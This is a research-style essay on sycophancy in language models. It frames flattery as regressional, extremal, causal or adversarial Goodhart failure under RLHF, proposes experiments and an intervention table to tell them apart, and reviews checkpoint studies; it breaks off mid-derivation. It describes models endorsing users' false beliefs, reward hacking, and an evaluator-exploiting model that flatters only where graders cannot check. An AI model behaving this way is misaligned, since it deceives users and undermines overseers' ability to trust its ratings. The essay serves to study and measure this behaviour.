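# Experiments for telling regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart apart in sycophancy

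## Sycophancy, training on ratings, and the kinds of Goodhart failure

Sycophancy in a language model is the habit of endorsing a user's beliefs or praising a user's work when the facts or the merits call for correction. Suppose a user writes that the Sun is yellow when viewed from space and asks for comment. The model drafts two replies. One agrees and adds that astronomers class the Sun as a yellow dwarf. The other explains that the Sun looks white from space, and that it looks yellow from the ground because the air scatters some of the blue light. A paid rater, without looking anything up, picks the reply that agrees because it sounds expert and fits what the rater already thought. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested crowdworkers in much this way on 266 misconceptions, including this one about the Sun. The workers usually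 chose the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Developers use choices like this one to train chatbots, so a vote for the wrong reply makes the model slightly more likely to agree with the next mistaken user. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, offers one way to explain how these small changes add up to a habit. The adage covers several mechanisms. The ratings may contain random error, which training rewards along with quality. Training may lead the model to write replies so unlike the rated ones that the ratings no longer track quality. Or the model may learn to exploit the weaknesses of whoever judges it. Any of these can produce the same flattering reply, so researchers can't tell them apart by reading the reply and need experiments to do it.

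### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Agreeing with a user is often correct, because users are often right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore count agreement only on prompts that convey a false belief, whether the user states it outright or implies it in the framing of a question. They write $A(x,y)$ for how strongly a reply $y$ endorses the stance in a prompt $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the sycophancy of a model $\pi$ as the average over false-stance prompts:

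$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[A(x,y)]$$

The function $A$ ignores accuracy altogether. What makes $S$ a measure of sycophancy is the choice of prompts.

A model may also agree with a user out of ignorance. If it says the Sun is yellow no matter who asks, the user's belief isn't what caused the agreement. The usual test asks the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's belief added, and compares the answers. Sharma and colleagues added a hesitant wrong suggestion to factual questions, which cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected. In another version, they challenged an answer the model had already given. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologized and switched to India when the user doubted it. They also asked for analyses of poems that the user had credited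 to the wrong poet, using only poems whose author the assistant could name when asked directly. The percentages apply only to the 2023 models tested, but the paired prompt remains the common template.

Sycophantic praise is harder to identify because there is no fact to check it against. Sharma and colleagues compared a model's feedback on the same argument, poem or math solution with and without a remark such as "I wrote the poem." The quality of a poem does not depend on who is asking, so a warmer verdict after the remark means that the user's stake influenced it. The comparison does not show which verdict was right, since the neutral one may have been too harsh. To call the praise undeserved, an experimenter needs an independent grade of the work.

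*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider definition with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift weakens what the paper calls epistemic integrity, meaning grounding in evidence and readiness to correct. Neither warmth alone nor a change of mind in response to new evidence meets the last condition. But a reply with no factual errors can meet all three, for instance by leaving out alternatives the user needed to hear. The wider definition probably catches real cases that the narrower one misses, but trained annotators have to judge every case, and the pilot that tested the scheme had 48 items. Experiments on Goodhart failure depend on a gold label, a trusted judgment of true quality that is used to measure the result but not in training. Gold labels are easiest to get where the user is plainly wrong, so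 the narrower definition suits these experiments better.

### How ratings become training

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which predicts which reply a rater would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its replies get high scores from the reward model.

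Raters mostly compare replies in pairs. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions, these comparisons are judgments that people make under time pressure and ambiguous instructions, and a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. To turn comparisons into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each reply a score $r$ and ties the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to the difference between their scores:

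$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. If one reply leads by one point, about 73% of raters pick it, and if it leads by three points, about 95% do. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages.

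The Bradley-Terry formula allows for random error in raters' choices. It can describe a rater who perceives each reply's score plus a random error and picks the reply with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the rater's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Raters can therefore disagree with one another without violating the model.

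The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing a loss for each comparison,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

which comes to about 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Now take the pair of replies about the Sun, and suppose that 60% of raters prefer the false one. The score difference that fits those votes best is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points in favor of the falsehood. Collecting ten times as many votes from the same kind of rater will pin down the 0.41 more exactly. It will not shrink it.

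In the last step the developers look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of replies is from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when the policy favors replies that were unlikely under the starting model. The KL penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times this divergence from the reward, so a lower $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

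In the ideal case, the exact solution to this problem is to multiply each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply. With $\lambda=1$, the trained policy agrees 54% of the time. Lowering $\lambda$ to $1/3$ strengthens the optimization without changing the raters' preference, and the trained policy then agrees 90% of the time.

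Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to apply the same pressure. It samples N replies, scores them all and keeps the top one. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it is easy to vary. In the example above, an agreeing reply wins whenever the sample contains one, so the rate of agreement is $1-0.7^N$, or 76% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 8. The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 2.5 at N = 32. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal pressure across methods.

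RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's later training. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and code, so a released chatbot's sycophancy may not come from ratings alone.

### Two gaps between the score and the truth

A reward model can mislead training because it predicts the raters' judgments badly or because the raters judge badly. Either fault can cause sycophancy.

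Suppose the raters reliably reward corrections, but most of the replies they preferred also happened to open warmly, and the reward model, fitted to a limited sample, gave warmth too much weight. It will then score a cheerful endorsement above a blunt correction that the raters would have chosen. More comparisons or a larger reward model should narrow this gap between the reward model and the raters. In the example of the Sun, the raters chose the falsehood themselves, so the gap is between the raters and the truth. A reward model that matches the raters more closely would not narrow that gap, because it would also reproduce their mistake.

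Shapira and colleagues isolate the raters' contribution to sycophancy by assuming a reward model with unlimited data and flexibility, which captures the raters' preferences as well as scores can. Sycophancy can still grow under optimization if the raters lean toward agreement. They take this as a sign that sycophancy comes from the raters' preferences and is not a failure of reward modeling. Their mathematics supports only the weaker claim that biased raters are enough to increase sycophancy. It doesn't show whether prediction errors add much in practice, and they grant that limited data and imperfect optimization could alter the effects.

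Gao and colleagues made the opposite simplification. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. This design cleanly measures the gap between reward model and rater, but it cannot measure the gap between rater and truth, because the gold model is the truth by definition. If the gold model had itself learned from people to reward agreement, a flattering policy would earn high gold scores and count as a success. Gao and colleagues call this missing gap the main limitation of their work. It is a serious limitation for a study of sycophancy, because the raters'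 own errors are among the main suspected causes.

Checking whether raters agree with one another does not close this gap either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who label under the same conditions may share biases caused by those conditions, and that standard agreement checks will miss them. Agreement checks also miss shared false beliefs. If five raters all think the Sun is yellow, they agree perfectly, and only a gold label from outside the pool of raters exposes the error.

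### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone optimizes a score despite the gaps where it is wrong. In a Goodhart failure, the model really does get better at raising the score, but the score doesn't quite match the goal. This differs somewhat from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new examples of the same task. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the link between a goal $G$ and a proxy $M$ can break.

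Regressional Goodhart is the mildest, and no imperfect measure escapes it. Its simplest model is $M=G+\text{noise}$: whoever selects for a high $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for lucky noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking a basketball team by height, which does predict ability, though a team of the tallest candidates will disappoint anyone who expected the full trend to hold. If goal and noise both follow normal distributions and the noise averages zero, the expected quality of an item with score $m$ is

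$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mu+(m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. With equal variances, half of any lead is luck. In a chatbot's training, a few replies that agree with mistaken users will have drawn careless raters, and selection keeps some of them.

Random noise in ratings favors replies that correct the user as often as replies that agree with them, so it weakens the push toward truth without adding a push toward agreement. If most raters give a bonus for agreement, that bonus does not average out, so it does not fit the noise model. It still fits the broad wording of regressional Goodhart, which covers any difference between proxy and goal.

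Extremal Goodhart needs stronger optimization. The proxy tracks the goal well enough over the range where people observed both, but selection then moves outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the proxy may be a simplification whose small errors grow toward the extremes, or that the relationship itself may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds what an anemometer can register. Sycophancy could arise this way if the rated replies run from curt to friendly and the friendlier ones are better. A reward model that extends this trend indefinitely will give its top score to gushing endorsement, which no rater ever saw. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o produced replies of about this kind. Lambert recounts that when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful." The reply looks extreme, but we can't tell from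 a single transcript whether extremal Goodhart caused it.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella, which goes together with rain but does not cause it. Agreement with the user is a natural candidate for such a feature. Where users are right most of the time, replies that agree with them will mostly be accurate, because the facts shape both the user's belief and a good answer. A reward model can therefore learn to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Training then adds agreement to replies, which raises the score while accuracy stays the same or falls. Nobody will notice as long as users are right, which is one more reason to test on false beliefs.

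Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent, pursuing its own goals, breaks the link between the proxy and the target. In the standard example, which may be a legend, officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A sycophantic example would be a policy that corrects users on points the rater can check and agrees with them on points the rater can't. Writers use the term both for training that merely selects whatever fools an evaluator and for a model that uses information about its evaluator. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments because they considered their models, which were of the GPT-3 generation, too weak for such strategies. They warned that more capable systems might break the trends they had found.

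The four kinds often occur together. An adversarial agent does its damage through the other three, by seeking out an extreme region, making existing noise worse, or interfering with a cause. Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional Goodhart to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial. If sycophancy followed that order, the strength of training at which it appeared would be a clue to its source. But the order is an informal expectation, and a bias that raters share can push a policy toward agreement from the first step of training.

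## What each kind of failure predicts in an experiment

Of the explanations for sycophancy, regressional Goodhart makes the most exact prediction. If the amount of random error is known, a short calculation gives the quality that selection should produce. The other explanations mostly predict a direction of change.

### Random error in the scores

Write $X$ for the true quality of a reply and $Z$ for the error in its score $M$, both measured from an average of zero. If they are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises with the score along the straight line from the previous section. The slope of that line is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score, and independence reduces the covariance to $\mathrm{Var}(X)$:

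$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\,m=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,m.$$

If $\mathrm{Var}(X)=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(Z)=0.25$, the slope is 0.8, so a reply that scores 3 points above average has an expected true quality 2.4 points above average. If $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ rises to 1, the slope falls to 0.5 and the expected quality to 1.5 points above average. The slope shrinks as the error grows but stays positive, so a higher score still means a better reply on average. Under these assumptions, stronger selection never lowers expected true quality.

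In practice an experimenter would usually fix the strength of selection and let the winning score vary. The best of 100 replies scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy. When noisier ratings raise the error variance from 0.25 to 1, the winner's score rises from 2.8 to 3.5 while its true quality falls from 2.2 to 1.8. This loss of quality is smaller than in the fixed-score example, so an experiment needs more prompts to detect it.

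The prediction of no decline depends on how the error is distributed. Gao and colleagues proved that the slope formula also holds approximately for small, bounded errors. When they saw gold scores rise and then fall, they concluded that either the errors broke these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure was involved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens when large errors are more common, assuming that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error is independent of it. With exponentially distributed errors, the quality of the selected items rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, which are occasionally enormous, it rises and then falls back to the average of unselected items, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, which carries no information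 about quality.

A decline alone therefore doesn't rule out random error, and an experimenter should compare scores with gold labels to see how the errors are distributed. A fall below the starting level is more informative. If the error is independent of quality, a better reply is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given score, so selection may fail to raise average quality but can't push it below where it started.

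### What tips the scores toward agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a correcting reply is one point better than an agreeing reply. The two scores have independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance. The agreeing reply scores higher 8% of the time when each error has a variance of 0.25, 24% when the variance is 1, and 41% when it is 9. This rate approaches 50% as the variance grows but never reaches it, so the errors give flattery no advantage. If the starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, selection on these scores should bring the rate below 30%.

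This prediction holds on average over many reward models. A single reward model, fitted to a small and noisy sample, may overvalue agreement by chance, and training will then amplify the error. Another sample could produce a model that undervalues agreement. An experimenter who trains only one reward model per condition could easily mistake a chance error for a bias.

For agreement to rise systematically, the scores must favor it in some way. Shapira and colleagues derived the condition. Let $p$ be the starting rate of agreement on a false-belief prompt and $\Delta$ the average score of agreeing replies minus that of correcting replies. Under weak optimization with KL penalty $\lambda$, the rate changes by approximately

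$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\lambda}.$$

With $p=0.3$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$, agreement rises from 30% to about 34%. If $\Delta$ is negative, agreement falls. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood, so training barely changes the agreement rate. Two models trained on the same ratings can therefore change by very different amounts, so an experimenter should measure the starting rate on each prompt.

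Stronger optimization, meaning a smaller $\lambda$, gives more weight to the highest scores. Agreeing replies become more common exactly when their average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ is higher than that of the other replies, where $r$ is a reply's score. This can happen even if agreeing replies have a lower average score, because a larger variance in their errors gives them more of the very highest scores.

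Shared rater bias works through the averages. Suppose that a correcting reply is worth one point, an agreeing reply is worth nothing, and raters add a bonus to any reply that agrees. Once the bonus exceeds one point, agreement wins. The error is no longer independent of quality, since on these prompts it is largest for the worst replies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the slope formula to errors that are correlated with quality:

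$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}.$$

They studied the case in which quality varies more than error, where the slope is always positive. If error varies more than quality, the slope can turn negative. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so a reply that scores 3 points above average is expected to be 0.75 points worse than average. Selecting for higher scores then lowers quality from the start. So whether a shared bias slows progress or reverses it depends on how large the bias is relative to the differences in quality that raters notice.

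How often raters choose the agreeing reply is an imperfect measure of their bias. Shapira and colleagues show that whether weak optimization increases agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Raters then pick agreement in about 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model scores agreeing replies slightly lower on average, and weak optimization reduces agreement.

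Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may be biased toward agreement because they share the user's misconception, or because they prefer a reply that feels supportive even when they know better. More knowledgeable raters should help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Other errors that raters share may be unrelated to agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* discusses strain on raters, which would increase sycophancy only if tired raters also favored agreeing replies, for instance because checking a claim takes effort.

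Extremal Goodhart can occur without unequal errors or biased raters. It begins only when optimization produces replies outside the range of those that were rated, so agreement should stay flat or fall at first and rise later. The sycophantic replies should also differ measurably from the rated ones, for example by being more effusive. If sycophancy rises while the replies still resemble the rated ones, that is evidence against the extremal explanation.

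### Where shared rater bias belongs

Researchers who accept that raters favor agreement can still disagree about which kind of Goodhart failure this preference causes. The definitions support at least three answers.

The broad definition of regressional Goodhart covers any difference between proxy and goal, so it can include a bonus that attaches to one type of reply. But such a bonus doesn't look much like ordinary noise, which counts against the regressional label. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a similar structure, in which a metric depends on the goal and also on a cause that its users have ignored. If this cause varies in the same way as the error the users had assumed, the result is worse regressional Goodhart. Otherwise, Manheim and Garrabrant treat it as extremal.

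The regressional reading suggests a remedy. Demski and Garrabrant describe a measure that is always either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds, while the true values have a variance of only 1. Anyone who knows this can nearly always tell which error occurred and remove it. Similarly, a developer who knew the size of the agreement bonus could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and optimization could exploit the detector's mistakes.

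The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional cases aren't Goodhart failures. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but no worse among the tallest players than among the rest. The objection fits shared rater bias fairly well. On the question about the Sun's color, raters who prefer the falsehood did so before anyone trained on their choices, so optimization makes the consequences worse without making the ratings less accurate.

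The causal reading attributes the failure to the link between agreement and quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) has a diagram where a spurious factor, such as length, affects the preference label directly rather than through true quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats sycophantic bias as the same kind of spurious attribute. Its experiments include a model trained to open its messages with "Sure, here is the response:" with probability 0.8. That phrase signals willingness but doesn't endorse any belief, so success at ignoring it is weak evidence about agreement with falsehoods.

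An experimenter can test the causal reading by adding agreement to a reply and holding everything else fixed. The score should rise while the gold label stays the same. *Beyond Reward Hacking* points out how hard it is to write a half-length version of a reply. Agreement is even harder to isolate, because changing "you're mistaken" to "you're right" also changes whether the reply is accurate. Edits to praise or tone are less likely to change accuracy, but they test a milder form of sycophancy.

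Whether a failure counts as causal also depends on the training method. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the label for cases where someone intervenes on the system. In their scheme, selecting among existing options gives regressional or extremal failures, even when someone has misunderstood the causes. Best-of-N only selects among replies, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. The same rater bias could therefore produce a regressional failure under best-of-N and, arguably, a causal failure under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues regard causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expected the two to behave alike in their experiments.

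The adversarial reading compares the policy to the cobra breeders, who in Manheim and Garrabrant's account discover a way to raise the metric that was constant or unobserved when the authorities chose that metric. A policy in training can likewise come to rely on a bonus for agreement that its developers never intended. But Manheim and Garrabrant also classify this as a causal failure, brought about by an agent. The online essayist complained that "adversarial" is very broad and refers to agents, whereas the other kinds are mostly statistical. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, a failure called "adversarial" because of who broke the proxy can also have one of the other labels, which describe how it broke.

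Demski and Garrabrant run into the same problem with an imagined AI that gives people a drug to make their preferences easier to satisfy. They suggest it could be classified as extremal, causal or a fifth kind, but don't choose among them.

An experimenter can also leave open how to classify shared rater bias, because its predictions don't change with the label. It should be treated as a separate explanation, mainly because collecting more votes from the same raters removes random error but not a shared bias. "Regressional" can then refer to random error alone, and "causal" to a reward model that learned to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, although the raters themselves prefer corrections when a user is wrong.

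### Two readings of "adversarial"

On the weak reading, training selects replies because they trigger an evaluator's errors, and the model doesn't need to know anything about the evaluator. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) finds across earlier work on reward hacking the idea that the gap between score and quality is a property of the proxy and doesn't depend on the optimizer's intent. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a large enough space of possible solutions will include some that carry out adversarial strategies, and a search for high scores can find one even if nobody planned it.

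To support the weak reading, an experimenter must show that the behavior follows a particular evaluator's errors. The experimenter could train one copy of a model with an evaluator that can't check dates and another copy with an evaluator that can't check arithmetic. If the weak reading is right, the first copy should learn to agree with false dates and the second with false sums. If both copies agree equally with both kinds of error, a general preference for agreement explains the result better. The two explanations become the same when every available evaluator has the same weakness, because that weakness is then a shared rater bias.

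On the strong reading of "adversarial", the model uses information about its evaluator to choose replies that the evaluator will misjudge. This is hard to define for sycophancy because the user's message already reveals what the user believes, and the user may also rate the reply. Every sycophantic reply uses that information. If using it were enough, all sycophancy would be adversarial in the strong sense, and the term would not help tell cases apart.

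A useful test must therefore vary some other fact about the evaluator, such as what it can check. The experimenter keeps the model's weights, the question and the user's belief the same, and changes only whether the grader is described as having an answer key or as judging by overall impression. The strong reading predicts that the model will endorse false beliefs more often when the grader has no key. A change of tone would not count as evidence, since a good writer also adapts to the reader, so the experimenter has to count errors against gold labels.

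Even a positive result could have a simpler cause. The model may have learned in training that certain descriptions go with looser answers, without working out what the grader would miss. Describing a weakness that never appeared in training makes this explanation less likely. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the model may not believe the description or may lack the skill to use it. Demski and Garrabrant add that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over to act.

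*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates two levels that roughly match these readings. One covers exploits of surface features that happen to earn reward, including sycophancy, wordiness and excessive politeness. The other covers cases in which the policy treats its evaluator as something to manipulate. This classification is a sensible default for sycophancy, but it doesn't establish which kind a particular model shows. A model could learn a crude habit of agreement early in training and later become more selective about whom it flatters.

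### Six interventions compared

Experimenters can change the ratings, the optimization or the evaluator. The table below compares six such interventions. In all but two columns, the outcome is how often the trained policy endorses false beliefs. In the column for a new evaluator, new raters from the same population score the unchanged policy's replies, and the outcome is how much of the score gained in training remains. In the column for information about the evaluator, the weights stay the same and only the description of the grader changes.

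If random rater error causes sycophancy, collecting more ratings per item should reduce it. If raters share a bias, extra ratings change little as long as the reward model learns from all of them. Keeping only the majority choice for each item is meant to clean the data, but it strengthens a shared bias. For example, if 60% of raters prefer a falsehood, a majority of five raters will prefer it 68% of the time.

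Raters with more expertise make fewer random mistakes, and they also share less bias if that bias comes from ignorance. They help less when the reward model fails outside the range of the rated replies, because the replies they rate are still inside that range. If the failure is adversarial in either sense, false agreement should persist mainly on topics that the experts can't check.

Fresh ratings of the policy's new outputs address that failure because raters now see the replies that the reward model overvalued. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting training into $k$ rounds with fresh ratings raises the gold score by an amount proportional to $\log k$. By the same calculation, fresh ratings don't reduce the regressional part of the loss, because each round brings new random errors of the same size. Fresh ratings also don't help when raters still prefer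 the agreeing reply after seeing it.

Cells with the same letter in a column contain the same prediction, so the intervention in that column won't separate those explanations. A cell with no letter contains a prediction that no other explanation in that column shares. Letters are unrelated across columns.

| Explanation | More ratings per item | More expert raters | Stronger optimization | Fresh ratings of new outputs | New evaluator | Information about the evaluator |
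|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, equal in agreeing and correcting replies (regressional) | Falls (A) | Falls (A) | Stays at or below the starting rate | Little change (A) | Part of the gain disappears (A) | No change (A) |
| Random error, larger in agreeing replies | Falls (A) | Falls (A) | Rises late (A) | Little change (A) | Part of the gain disappears (A) | No change (A) |
| Shared rater bias | Little change (B); rises under majority voting | Falls if raters were ignorant (A); little change if they like support (B) | Rises from the start (B) | Little change (A) | Gain remains (B) | No change (A) |
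| Reward model treats agreement as a sign of accuracy (causal) | Little change (B) | Little change (B) | Rises from the start (B) | Falls (B) | Gain disappears (C) | No change (A) |
| Replies leave the range of the rated ones (extremal) | Little change (B) | Little change (B) | Rises late (A) | Falls (B) | Gain disappears (C) | No change (A) |
| Training selects for one evaluator's errors (adversarial, weak) | Little change (B) | Moves to what experts can't check (C) | Rises late (A) | Falls, then returns at new weak points (C) | Gain disappears (C), or remains if the weakness is common (B) | No change (A) |
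| Model uses information about its evaluator (adversarial, strong) | Little change (B) | Moves to what experts can't check (C) | Rises late (A) | Falls, then returns at new weak points (C) | Gain disappears (C), or remains if the weakness is common (B) | Errors follow the described weakness |

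## Testing whether preference ratings cause the sycophancy

The explanations above all assume that a model becomes sycophantic because its developers optimized it against ratings. But a model could also learn sycophancy earlier, from its pretraining text or from the example answers it was trained to imitate. In that case, changing the raters would have little effect on sycophancy, and an experimenter who saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the raters were unbiased.

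Researchers can test whether preference ratings cause the sycophancy by comparing checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. A few developers publish one for each stage of training, so researchers can give the same sycophancy test to the base model, which has had only pretraining, to the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations of good answers, and to the model after preference training. If ratings are the cause, sycophancy should be low after SFT and rise during preference training. Several groups ran this comparison in 2026, relying heavily on OLMo and Tülu 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI.

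Both families use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy on pairs of replies to make the chosen reply more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. Human raters judged few of the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports that a GPT model judged the pairs for Tülu 3. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers marked the larger model's reply as chosen without having the replies judged. Comparing these checkpoints therefore tests preference training as a method, and human ratings only indirectly.

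### Scores before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests, all scored as percentages, on every stage of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, a small open model from Hugging Face. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a math or medical question when pushed toward a wrong one. An opinion test measures how often the model sides with a view the user has stated, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and similar posts, and measures how often replies validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. SycEval comes closest to sycophancy as defined here because it is the only one of the three with correct answers.

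| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
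| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score after SFT is already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raises the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Raters who reward agreement during preference training can't explain sycophancy that was there before it. The largest rise after SFT, OLMo 3's jump from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, came during a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which uses no preference ratings.

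The average does not show how much the families differ. Three of the four rises occurred in OLMo 3, one on each test. ELEPHANT includes posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and validating them is close to undeserved praise. OLMo 3 validated them 74% of the time after SFT and 88% after DPO, while the rate fell in the other two families. Preference training may therefore matter much more in some pipelines than in others.

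The scores for base models are the least reliable. Base models have no chat format, so Yang and colleagues had to write their SycEval conversations as plain text. The text after the user's objection ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change. On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent enough to score. The comparison between SFT and preference training avoids most of these problems.

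Other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already gone through preference training. Human raters could have made them sycophantic, and the new model could have learned it by imitating them. If the new model is sycophantic right after SFT, its own preference training can't be the source, but the earlier models' raters still could be. A model fine-tuned only on demonstrations written by people would be a cleaner test.

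Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, so they concluded that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy. Counting examples probably understates the effect of preference training, because DPO learns from the difference between two replies, and the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families.

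### What an answer-change rate measures

Most of these studies count how often a model abandons a correct answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show that this rate combines how far a claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They used multiple-choice questions, where the model's probability for each option can be read off directly. Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the wrong option that the user suggests. The model's lead before the suggestion is

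$$\mathrm{gap}_0=\log p_0(a)-\log p_0(x),$$

and $\mathrm{gap}(s)$ is the same difference after the suggestion $s$. The push is the part of the lead that the suggestion removes:

$$\mathrm{push}=\mathrm{gap}_0-\mathrm{gap}(s).$$

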